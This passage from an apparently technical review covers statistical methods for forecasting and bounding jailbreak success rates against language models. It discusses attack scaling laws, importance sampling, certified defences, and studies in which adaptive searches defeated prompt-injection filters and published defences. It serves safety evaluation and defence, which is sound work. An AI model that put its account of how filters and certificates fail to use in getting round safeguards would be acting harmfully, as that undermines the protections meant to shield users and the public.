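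The formula can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given ASR, but this estimate is much more sensitive to a than the forecast ASR is. With an ASR@100 of 40% and a = 0.3, reaching 95% takes about 400,000 attempts. It would take 2 million if a were 0.25, and 120,000 if a were 0.35. Changing a from 0.25 to 0.35 raises the forecast ASR at 10,000 attempts only from 81% to 88%. Feng and colleagues made close estimates in three trials, for instance forecasting 466 attempts when the true number was 484, but they started from 200 attempts and so did not have to extrapolate far.

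For a fixed budget, testing more requests usually improves the estimate of *a* more than making extra attempts at each one. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues got the steadiest estimates of *a* from about 10 attempts at each of 1,000 requests. Public collections often have fewer than 1,000 requests, and a tester who has only 159 should test them all and use the rest of the budget for repeat attempts.

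### When attack methods change places

An attack with a higher ASR@1 than another can have a lower ASR@N. Feng and colleagues found such a case when attacking GPT-4.1-mini. One attack, ADV-LLM, adds text written by a trained model to the request. The other makes the same kinds of random changes as Hughes and colleagues did. The table shows the rates implied by the beta distributions fitted to each attack.

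| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Random text changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

In the measured results, random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, against 75% for ADV-LLM. The fitted exponents are 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for random changes. ADV-LLM works right away on many requests and hardly ever on others, whereas each random change has a small chance of working on nearly any request. If attackers can automate their attempts, a developer who ranked the two methods by ASR@1 would prepare for the wrong one.

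The same reversal can occur between target models. If one model has an ASR@1 of 1% with an exponent of 1, and another has an ASR@1 of 3% with an exponent of 0.1, the first looks safer in a single-attempt test. But after 100 attempts, the first model's ASR is about 50%, compared with about 30% for the second.

Comparisons of this kind require attempts that differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts can differ only if there is randomness in how the attack writes the prompt, or in the target model or its defences. Without such randomness, more attempts give no new information. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses per request divided by the number of attempts, which was between 0.97 and 1 in its main experiments.

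Even when all the responses differ, sampling another response to an old prompt may help an attacker less than trying a new prompt. *Escaping Alignment* models the two separately. Under its model, sampling another response to the same altered prompt helps about as much as altering the prompt again, but only for the first few responses. For the two Qwen chat models it studied, the fitted values imply that returns start to diminish at roughly six to nine responses per prompt. After that, the attacker is mostly retrying altered prompts that the chat model reliably refuses.

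### Whether the curve keeps its shape

A beta distribution gives no weight to a success probability of exactly zero, so SABER forecasts that every request will eventually succeed. That may be wrong, because a filter might block some requests however the attacker words them. Feng and colleagues describe an extension for this case, in which a share z of requests never succeeds and the rest follow a beta distribution. The ASR then levels off at 1 − z.

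A small test cannot distinguish a case where every request can eventually succeed from one where some never can. In the middle row of the earlier table, every request can succeed, the exponent is 0.3 and the ASR is 41% after 100 attempts. In a second case, a quarter of the requests can never succeed, and the success probabilities of the rest follow a beta distribution with an exponent of 0.51 and b = 27.5. Up to 100 attempts, the two curves differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too little to detect with 159 requests. At 10,000 attempts, the ASR is 84% in the first case and 71% in the second. With more attempts, the first approaches 100%, while the second never exceeds 75%.

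Feng and colleagues tested the fit of a beta distribution on 12 combinations of attack, target and judge. Nine passed, one was marginal and two failed. Passing is weak evidence for a forecast over many more attempts, because that forecast depends most on the part of the distribution closest to zero, where the only data are requests with no successes.

*Escaping Alignment* finds the opposite kind of error, arguing that the exponent increases with N rather than staying constant. In its data on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after a few hundred, with no sign of levelling off. Instead of a beta distribution, it proposes a roughly log-normal one, in which fewer requests have success probabilities extremely close to zero. The unbroken share therefore falls faster than any fixed power of N.

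The log-normal model forecast the unbroken share more accurately than SABER's beta distribution. With both fitted to at most 100 altered versions per request and extended to 10,000, the log-normal estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.2, while the beta estimate was off by a factor of 1.7 for one Qwen model and 1.9 for the other. The log-normal model also did better with a stricter judge, and when fitted to half of the requests and tested on the other half. But it had the advantage of being fitted to 300 responses per version. The tested models are also small open models that the attack breaks easily, and most of the experiments added noise directly to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside user can't do.

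Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, also report curves that fall faster than a power law, and attribute them to the strength of the attack. Under a weak attack, some requests remain almost perfectly safe and the average follows a power law. A strong enough attack gives even the safest request some minimum chance of succeeding, and the unbroken share then behaves like

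1 − ASR@N ≈ C N^(−a) e^(−gN)

where g depends on that minimum chance. The exponential factor eventually dominates. In their experiments, a small Llama model under attack showed this faster pattern, while a stronger GPT model stayed close to the power law.

*Escaping Alignment* suggests that such curves can arise simply because the list of requests is finite. Once the attacker has broken nearly every other request, only the hardest request's own exponential curve remains. In the paper's data, the switch to exponential decline came later for longer lists, as expected under this explanation. This does not rule out the effect of strong attacks, but it means that an exponential drop on a list of a few hundred requests may reveal little about requests left off the list. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* fits a different curve, a saturating exponential,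 to success as a function of the attacker's computing resources.

Requests that can never succeed make a SABER forecast too high, and an exponent that grows with N makes it too low. The second error seems to have been more common so far. Nine of SABER's 12 forecasts of ASR@1000 were too low and two were too high, and the original power-law forecasts also tended to be too low for the models that attackers broke most often. But in all 12 of SABER's tests, the attacks eventually succeeded on at least 72% of requests. A model that refuses much more reliably may have more requests that never succeed, so its forecasts may not err in the same direction.

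### What both forecasts take for granted

Feng and colleagues also show that the chance of a failure depends on whether the extra prompts go to one request or to many. With the same beta distribution as before (a one-attempt rate of 1.4% and an exponent of 0.3), a hundred attempts at one randomly chosen request have a 41% chance of at least one success. A hundred prompts that each attack a different randomly chosen request have a 76% chance, because a few of those requests are likely to be easy. A developer worried about a determined user with one goal needs the 41% figure, while one worried about any failure across requests needs the 76% figure.

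Both methods assume that the prompts being forecast come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues suggest bringing the two closer by testing on past usage or running a small trial before launch. Feng and colleagues stress that a and b are specific to the requests, attack, target and judge used, and that changing any of these can change the forecast. *Escaping Alignment* also found that switching judges changed the fitted constants, though its model still forecast well.

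Neither method gives a worst-case guarantee. Jones and colleagues forecast a single value without error bars, and the worst prompt in a real deployment depends partly on chance. Feng and colleagues provide a confidence interval, but it assumes the beta distribution is correct and accounts only for chance variation in the estimate of the parameter a. In the example with and without unbreakable requests, an interval calculated from the first distribution could easily exclude the true rate of 71%.

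The tested range is also small compared with real use. Jones and colleagues forecast the worst prompt for at most 900 times as many prompts as they had tested, and SABER's main results cover a tenfold increase in attempts. Going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold increase. Jones and colleagues expect their line to extend that far, but nobody has checked, because that would require measuring the elicitation probabilities of a billion prompts.

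Kazdan and colleagues also require each attempt to be an independent draw with the same chance of success. This excludes attackers who use earlier refusals to improve their next prompt. Attackers who don't learn from refusals can also break the condition by switching methods. For example, an attacker could try each request a few times with ADV-LLM and then switch to the random text changes, and neither method's fitted curve would forecast the result.

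## Rare-event estimates and formal bounds

A forecast fits a curve to the failures that a test has found and extends it beyond them. A tester can instead make failures more common during the test, count them, and correct the estimate for the increase. Other methods calculate bounds without fitting a curve. The meaning of a result depends on whether the prompt or the response is random.

### Importance sampling

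Importance sampling draws responses to a prompt from a different model, called the proposal, which fails much more often than the target model, and weights each response to correct for the difference. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives response y to the prompt, q(y) the probability that the proposal gives it, and J(y) the judge's verdict (1 for a failure and 0 otherwise). The estimate from n responses is

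(1/n) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] J(yᵢ)

A harmful response that the proposal produces 100 times as often as the target model counts as a hundredth of a failure. On average, the estimate equals the target model's elicitation probability, provided the proposal can produce every harmful response the target model can.

Suppose the target model begins by agreeing to help in 2 of every 10,000 responses, gives harmful help in half of those, and otherwise refuses. Its elicitation probability is 0.0001. The proposal agrees half the time and then continues exactly as the target model would, so each response that begins with agreement has a weight of 0.0002/0.5 = 0.0004. About 250 of 1,000 responses sampled from the proposal give harmful help, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0004/1,000 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 5% of its value. Direct sampling would need more than 3 million responses to be as precise.

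The method can be very inaccurate when some weights are extreme. Suppose the target model also fails in a way that the tester did not foresee. In 3 of every 10,000 responses, it refuses in the first sentence and then answers anyway. The proposal produces this failure only once in 100,000 responses. The true elicitation probability is now 0.0004, but a run of 1,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the second kind of failure. The estimate is then about 0.0001, a quarter of the true value, and the standard error is as small as before, so it doesn't reveal the problem. In the other 1% of runs, a single response with a weight of 30 raises the estimate to about 0.03, which is 75 times too high. Because of these rare overestimates, the average over many runs is correct.

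In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to measure failures to refuse. They first sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. Across 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

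Angell and colleagues built each proposal from the target model to avoid sampling so many responses. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's internal activations that is associated with refusing, and partly removing it makes the model refuse less. The altered model has to stay close to the original because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios between the target model's and the proposal's probabilities for each token. If the target model gives each of 200 tokens 0.9 times the probability that the proposal gives it, the weight is 0.9^200, less than one in a billion. They therefore blended the two models' token probabilities, and also tried switching to the unaltered model after the first few tokens, which makes every later ratio equal to 1.

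With 1,000 responses per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct responses. Across their experiments, they report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But they left out requests for which direct sampling had found no failures, so the comparison is weak evidence about probabilities far below 1 in 10,000. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, too low to check with 10,000 direct responses.

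A paraphrase of that request had an estimated elicitation probability of 0.15%, about 300 million times as high. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, with no attempt to trick the target model, and found that rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when another user words the same request differently. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

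In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) guide the sampling while the responses are being written. In sequential Monte Carlo, a program extends many partial responses in parallel, regularly drops the unpromising ones and copies the promising ones, and tracks weights that correct for this. According to Nazeri and colleagues, a trained predictor of harmfulness is used to identify the promising partial responses.

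### When the prompt is random

The same formula works when the prompts are random and the response to each is fixed. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this case in transformers with one to four layers, far smaller than any chatbot. They drew each token of a prompt independently and had the model always choose its most likely next token. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token, a simple stand-in for harmful behaviour. The models were small enough that they could measure the true probabilities with 4.3 billion random prompts. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 model calls to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

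Importance sampling was the most accurate method. It searched for prompts that made the chosen token more likely, so it could fail if it found none that produced the token. To avoid needing such a prompt, Wu and Hilton also fitted distributions to the models' internal activations or output scores and extrapolated to the values that would produce the token. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than direct sampling.

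In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest events. The best extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treats two parts of each activation as independent when they may not be. Parulekar and Liu instead used multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a product of larger ones. Their version was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but the extrapolation method could score better when underestimates counted much more heavily.

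Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied splitting to full-sized models, using only prompts and responses. They measured the chance of extremely long or repetitive responses rather than failures to refuse. Each prompt came from 200 random numbers, which a fixed procedure turned into 40 tokens, so small changes to the numbers gave similar prompts. The test of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort went as follows:

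1. Draw 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses, all of them at least 492 tokens.
2. Make small random changes to those prompts to generate 900 more, rejecting any whose response is shorter than 492 tokens.
3. Keep the top tenth again, which raises the cut-off to 1,022 tokens, and repeat to raise it to 2,243.
4. Count the responses in the last set that reach 6,000 tokens.

The share in the last step was 23.3%, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. The test used 3,700 prompts, and the same number of direct draws would have produced about one such response on average.

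The estimate applies only to that strange distribution of prompts. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them, and replacing the small model that turned the numbers into tokens changed the estimate for one open model by a factor of almost 60. Splitting also needs a score that rises gradually as responses get closer to the failure. Response length works this way, but a judge that scores every refusal as 0 can't distinguish the refusals that were close to failing, so a refusal test would need a judge that gives intermediate scores for partial help.

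These methods suggest a way to estimate a failure rate from a deliberate search for failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) learns a distribution concentrated on inputs that often cause errors, samples from it, and reweights the results to estimate the error rate on the original distribution. A red team could do the same if it knew how likely each prompt was under both its own generator and the distribution of interest. But generators that rewrite, filter and combine attacks rarely provide the probability of each prompt they produce, and nobody knows how likely real users are to send it.

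### Adding up harmful branches

An importance-sampling estimate can be too high or too low. Nazeri and colleagues instead calculate a lower bound, with no sampling error, on one prompt's elicitation probability. The prompt, the model, its sampling settings and the judge are fixed, and only the response is random.

The possible responses to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a choice of next token, and the model assigns it a probability. Suppose three successive tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.2 and 0.5, and the judge classifies the text so far as harmful. All responses that begin this way count as harmful, and their combined probability is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.001. If the program finds a separate harmful branch with a probability of 0.0003, the elicitation probability is at least 0.0013. Further searching can only raise this bound, which needs no confidence level because the program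 takes the probabilities directly from the model.

Since the whole tree is too large to search, the program explores likely branches whose internal activations resemble those of harmful responses. Poor guidance lowers the bound, but the bound is still valid. The table shows five of the seven experiments, run at a temperature of 1.0 with each step limited to the ten most likely tokens. Both methods could generate up to 1,000 tokens in total.

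| Request and model | Failures in direct sampling | 95% interval from sampling | Lower bound from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives, Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 5.2% | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Explosives, Phi-4 | 0% | 0% to 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Bank robbery, Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 0% to 10.2% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Bank robbery, Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 2.4% to 20.7% | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Wi-Fi hacking, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 0.6% to 16.1% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

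In the first row, direct sampling could not rule out a failure probability of zero, but the tree shows that the probability is at least about one in 2.4 million. Ten million responses to that prompt would therefore include at least four failures on average. The bound in the second row is one in 44 trillion, which is too small to matter in practice. When the choice of tokens is not limited, a model gives every possible text some probability, so showing that a failure is possible means little unless the bound is reasonably large. The highest bound in the seven experiments was about one in 750,000.

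When failures are common, direct sampling works far better than tree search. In the fourth row, its lower limit is almost 6 million times the bound from the tree. The harmful responses are probably spread over an enormous number of wordings, each very unlikely. Sampling estimates their total probability directly, whereas the tree search has to find each wording and add its probability to the total.

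The bound is certain only if the judge classifies responses correctly. In most of the experiments, the judge was a list of keywords, such as the names of three chemicals. It counted one response as harmful even though the response listed the explosive itself, under another name, as an ingredient. Counting a whole branch as harmful also assumes that a response stays harmful however it continues. This is always true with a keyword list, but a human judge might change the verdict if a retraction followed.

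### Why proving safety is harder

A program can show that a model is unsafe on a prompt by adding up the probabilities of the failures it finds, even if it ignores most of the tree. An upper bound has to account for the rest of the tree. To show that the elicitation probability is at most 0.1%, the program would have to find complete harmless responses with a combined probability of at least 99.9%. This is hard because a model can word a refusal in many ways. If it gives each token of its most likely 100-token refusal a probability of 0.9, that exact refusal has a probability of only about 0.003%.

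Importance sampling has the same asymmetry. Its estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times too high. Dividing the estimate by 20 gives a 95% lower bound, however extreme the weights are. No similar rule limits how far the estimate can fall below the true value, as the example with two kinds of failure shows.

Importance sampling also does not make a test with no observed failures more informative. Suppose a tester draws half of the responses from the target model and half from a model that fails more often. No importance weight can then exceed 2. If n responses contain no failures, the mixture's failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so the target model's rate is below about 6/n, twice the bound from n responses drawn directly from the target model. To improve on direct sampling, the tester would have to prove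 that the proposal distribution produces every harmful response more often than the target model does, including responses that nobody has seen.

An upper bound on the failure rate therefore requires direct sampling, an almost exhaustive search, or a proof that covers many cases at once.

### Certifying a programmed distribution

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses direct sampling and focuses on specifying exactly what the test samples from. Lumos is a programming language for describing random prompts. In one example, the programmer supplies a network of harmful questions with links between related ones. The program picks a random path through the network and asks the model those questions in order, in one conversation. The model fails if any of its answers is harmful.

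The network, the program and the target model are fixed, while the path and the answers are random. The program draws each conversation independently by the same rules, so a Clopper-Pearson interval bounds the share of safe conversations. Each draw requires one conversation. An ordinary refusal test with a fixed generator gives the same statistical guarantee, and neither guarantee covers techniques that the programmer left out. But anyone can read the program, rerun it or change it.

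As with any such interval, the number of draws limits the guarantee. Fifty draws without a failure certify a safety rate of only 93%, and certifying 99.9% takes about 3,700 such draws.

Showing that a model is unsafe takes far fewer samples when failures are common. Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave incorrect and unsafe responses at least 90% of the time in driving scenes with right turns in the rain. They also found, with 95% confidence, that Qwen-3 (4B) had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under their adversarial prompts. For that result, they sampled prompts and used a separate verifier to bound each prompt's leak probability, so they did not have to sample responses.

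### Certificates for nearby prompts

Smoothing certificates cover every prompt within a stated distance of a given one, no matter how an attacker finds it. They require changing the system so that it makes many copies of each prompt with some tokens randomly hidden or replaced, runs the model on each copy, and decides based on the share of copies that get a particular result. If an attacker changes two tokens, copies in which both are hidden are unaffected.

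Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, apply this to refusals. Each copy keeps k of the prompt's N tokens, chosen at random, and the system refuses if the model refuses most copies. Suppose the model refuses a share s of the copies, and an attacker then replaces r tokens. The share of copies that contain none of the replaced tokens is

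u = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens out of N. At worst, the attacker changes the result for every other copy, so the system is certain to keep refusing if

s − (1 − u) > 1/2

For a 20-token prompt with 5 tokens kept, u is 0.55 when the attacker replaces two tokens, so the model has to refuse more than 95% of the copies. If it does, the guarantee covers about 2 trillion untested prompts, given a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. With three replacements, u falls to 0.40, and even a model that refused every copy would not meet the condition. Keeping only 2 tokens would allow five replacements, but the model would have to recognise a harmful request from two tokens.

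The condition in Cheng and colleagues' algorithm is looser and does not guarantee a majority. With three replacements, it would certify a model that refused 61% of the copies, even though an attacker might reduce that share to about 1%. They also report that their system cut the success rate of one kind of attack on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. This result was measured against particular attacks and does not depend on the certificate.

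Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, certify a detector that screens prompts, rather than the model's refusals. In one version, the system hides each token with probability β. If the detector flags a share s of the copies of a harmful prompt, then after an attacker changes d tokens it still flags at least

s − (1 − β^d)

Chen and colleagues set β to 10% in their main experiment, so only 1% of copies hide both of two changed tokens. Even a perfect detector is therefore guaranteed to flag only 1% of the copies. To get a useful certificate, they had to make the system reject a prompt when the detector flagged more than about 1 copy in 22,000. In their sensitivity check, the average certified distance fell to zero at thresholds of 10% and 50%. Applying the low threshold reliably would require running the detector on tens of thousands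 of copies of each user's prompt.

The estimates of s used a million copies of each of 50 harmful prompts, for a total of 50 million detector runs for each combination of detector and noise. For a detector based on GPT-4o, the average certified distance was about two tokens. Each certificate has 99% confidence, but across 50 prompts the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 40%.

An earlier defence, SmoothLLM, alters characters instead of tokens. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the attacker's added text have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. In one test on Llama 2, the attack's fitted success rate fell below 5% after six random changes but levelled off at about 1.3% instead of reaching zero. They replace the assumption with a success rate estimated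 from such tests. This makes the certificate more realistic, but it then covers only attacks that weaken in the same way as the tested ones, rather than every attack within a given distance.

### Edit distance and meaning

The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. "How do I pick a lock?" and "How do I pick a book?" differ by one word but ask for different things. "What's the way to open a door without its key?" is much closer in meaning to the first question but shares few words with it. A paraphrase, a translation or a fictional setting can change or add dozens of tokens, and a certificate that covers only two changed tokens does not apply to such rewrites.

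Better mathematics would not much improve the guarantees for short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand how many tokens they would have to remove from each request to eliminate its harmful meaning, and the average was about three. A detector certified for larger changes would have to flag some prompts that were no longer harmful. By this estimate, the average certified distance should not exceed 2.12 tokens, and their GPT-4o detector already reached 2.02. When they repeated each request five times to make longer prompts, the limit rose to 14.6 tokens, but the best certificates for a Llama 3 detector reached only about 7.

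Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates may have to measure the distance between prompts by meaning. To adapt smoothing to paraphrases, researchers would need a random rewording method that produces nearly the same distribution of rewordings for any two prompts with the same meaning. They would also have to prove how much the two distributions overlap, which is easy to calculate when the method hides tokens but not when a model writes the paraphrases.

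## Why sampled tests do not bound a deliberate attacker

When 10,000 sampled prompts produce no failures, the upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate applies to prompts from the same generator. Users write their own prompts, and some want the model to fail. How well the bound holds against these users depends on how much their prompts differ from the generator's and whether they use the model's answers to choose what to try next.

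### From the test to real use

Let Q(x) be the probability that the generator writes prompt x, P(x) the probability that a user sends it, and e(x) its elicitation probability. If no prompt is more than M times as likely under P as under Q, then

Σₓ P(x) e(x) ≤ M Σₓ Q(x) e(x)

so the failure rate in use is at most M times the failure rate in the test. With M = 100, a bound of 0.03% becomes 3%.

The true rate can be as high as this formula allows. Suppose 1% of the generator's prompts use role play, and the model fails on 3% of those and on nothing else. Its failure rate in the test is 0.03%, but attackers who send only role-play prompts will succeed 3% of the time.

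M is hard to find. With about 10^65 fluent prompts of 50 tokens, a generator may give any particular one a probability of around 10^−65. If someone posts that prompt on a forum and it comes to make up one in a million of the messages a chatbot receives, M is 10^59 and the bound is useless. A tester can get a smaller M by comparing categories of prompt instead, such as role play or translation, but must assume that users' role-play prompts resemble the generator's.

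Users may also send prompts that the generator never produces. If these make up a share w of use, the bound becomes w plus M × 0.03%, where M now covers only the other prompts. A generator that produces only English prompts therefore can't support a bound below 1% if 1% of users write in other languages. If an attacker uses only prompts that the generator never produces, w is 1 and there is no bound.

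An experiment by FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, shows how much the choice of prompts can matter even when they are built from the same components. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used 67 attack components, most of them adapted from public sources. They combined the components at random to make 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 combinations. The team then counted universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

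| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's attacks succeeded 12 times as often as random ones against Grok 4.5 and 26 times as often against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the expert invented no new components and did not tailor the attacks to any model.

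For the other two models, a clean sample of 1,000 puts an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of random combinations that are universal jailbreaks. But the components allow more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% could still mean 300,000 universal jailbreaks. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

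### The average and the worst prompt

A sampled test estimates the average of e(x) over the generator's prompts, while an attacker looks for a prompt where e(x) is as high as possible. Suppose one prompt in a million always works and the rest never do. The failure rate is 0.0001%, and a test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding the one that works. An attacker who finds that prompt will succeed every time, and so will anyone who copies it.

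An adaptive attacker may need far fewer tries than random guessing would. Imagine an attack with 20 features that can each be on or off, where only one of the million or so combinations works. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker has to guess, which takes about a million tries on average. If each response shows whether the last change helped, the attacker can settle the features one at a time, in about 20 tries. Real responses are less informative, but any information they give makes the search faster than the detection probability of a random test would suggest.

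An adaptive attacker chooses prompts based on how the target model responds, so there is also no fixed distribution P to compare with Q. Forecasts of the worst prompt in a larger random sample don't solve this problem, because a search could find a worse one.

### Whether a working prompt must exist

A model might have no prompt that reliably makes it fail. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain assumptions such a prompt always exists. They score the behaviour in each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) and treat the model L as a mixture of two components:

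L = αL₋ + (1 − α)L₊

L₋ behaves badly, L₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model has seen a prompt. Training a model to behave well makes α small.

A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the bad component are

[α / (1 − α)] × [L₋(s) / L₊(s)]

Suppose the attacker writes the prompt in sentences typical of L₋, and each one raises the logarithm of these odds by at least β on average. The bad component then outweighs the good one after about ln(1/α)/β sentences, however small α was. To bring the average score to within ε of the level γ that L₋ is assumed never to exceed, the theorem requires a prompt of

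(1/β) [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4]

sentences. In experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated that ln(1/α) was between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. If the values are 20 and 10, the bad component starts with a weight of about 1 in 485 million, but two sentences are enough to make the odds even. Training that made α another million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences.

Other precautions also force the attacker to write a longer prompt, but they don't rule out the attack. If the developer samples 1,000 responses and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs ln(1,000)/β more sentences, or 0.7 in this example. If the developer adds a protective system prompt, the attack must be longer roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's earlier refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write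 enough to outweigh them.

The theorem requires more than a probability above zero to guarantee that a behaviour can be elicited. L₋ must behave badly on average after every possible prompt, and its text must stay distinguishable from that of L₊ as the prompt grows. If a model gave a harmful answer at random once in a billion responses, whatever the prompt, no prompt could raise that rate. The theorem would not apply, because no part of the model would behave badly all the time.

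Real models are not like this, since even ordinary paraphrases can change an elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. That makes the conclusion plausible, but it doesn't show that a model is a mixture of the kind the proof requires. Nobody can extract L₋ from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a copy of Llama 2 13B chat, trained to behave badly, as a stand-in. Prompts made from its sentences got the original chat model to behave badly within a few sentences, about as fast as the theory predicts. But the experiments concerned traits such as agreeableness, and a model that takes on a bad persona may still not give correct and detailed help with a weapon.

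### Filters, bans and cost

The theorem applies to a language model with fixed weights, but refusal tests usually target a system that includes other defences. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a limit on prompt length could act as a guardrail, and they recommend methods that control the model as it generates text. A separate filter could also help, and if it blocked every harmful response, it wouldn't matter how readily the model produced them.

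Real filters make mistakes, and an attacker can search for those too. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran an automated search against four prompt-injection filters, using each filter's confidence score as feedback. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

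Developers can also ban users who keep trying. Suppose each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, and each failed attempt has a 2% chance of getting the account banned. The attacker then has about a 5% chance of succeeding before being banned, and will need about 21 accounts on average. Bans make the search harder, but they hardly affect someone who develops the attack on another system and uses it once. A ban can also come too late. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that in the GAO's covert tests, one platform locked the investigators' account only after it had given them the information.

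### When someone tried harder

The search against the four filters was part of a larger study of 12 published defences against harmful requests or prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, adapted it and set no tight limit on computation. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. Against one defence, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and their search 96%. Against two others, the success rate rose from as little as 1% to more than 95%.

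The low figures may have been accurate for the attacks that the original developers tried, but developers often design a defence around known attacks and then test it on similar ones. Errors in judging are unlikely to explain the high figures, since Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. But the high figures are for a determined attacker with plenty of computing power, so they don't predict how often a casual one would succeed.

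An attack's success also depends on what the attacker knows. One of the defences works partly by hiding information from the attacker. The search succeeded against it 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had the details.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. An automated search can therefore fail where a working attack exists. The comparison doesn't show that a typical participant would beat the program, because it sets one program against the combined efforts of many people.

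Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters trained on AI-written examples of permitted and forbidden content. In a two-month bounty programme, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying to find one technique that would get a protected model to answer ten forbidden questions. None succeeded. Anthropic then revised the filters to refuse fewer harmless requests and tested the new version on 10,000 automatically written attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 86% without the filters.

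In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a protected model to answer eight questions. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them used a technique that Anthropic judged universal.

This is consistent with the bounty result. If each participant counts as one trial, no successes among 183 people give an upper bound of 1.6% on the share who would succeed, and one in 339 is 0.3%, which is below that bound. The systems and questions also differed. Anthropic points out that the public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader quickly told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and the company left the filters unchanged all week, although in real use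 it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the filters.

Further testing then revealed two new classes of attack, and Anthropic's researchers redesigned the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new designs by the number of serious weaknesses red-teamers found. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

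| System | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier filters | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
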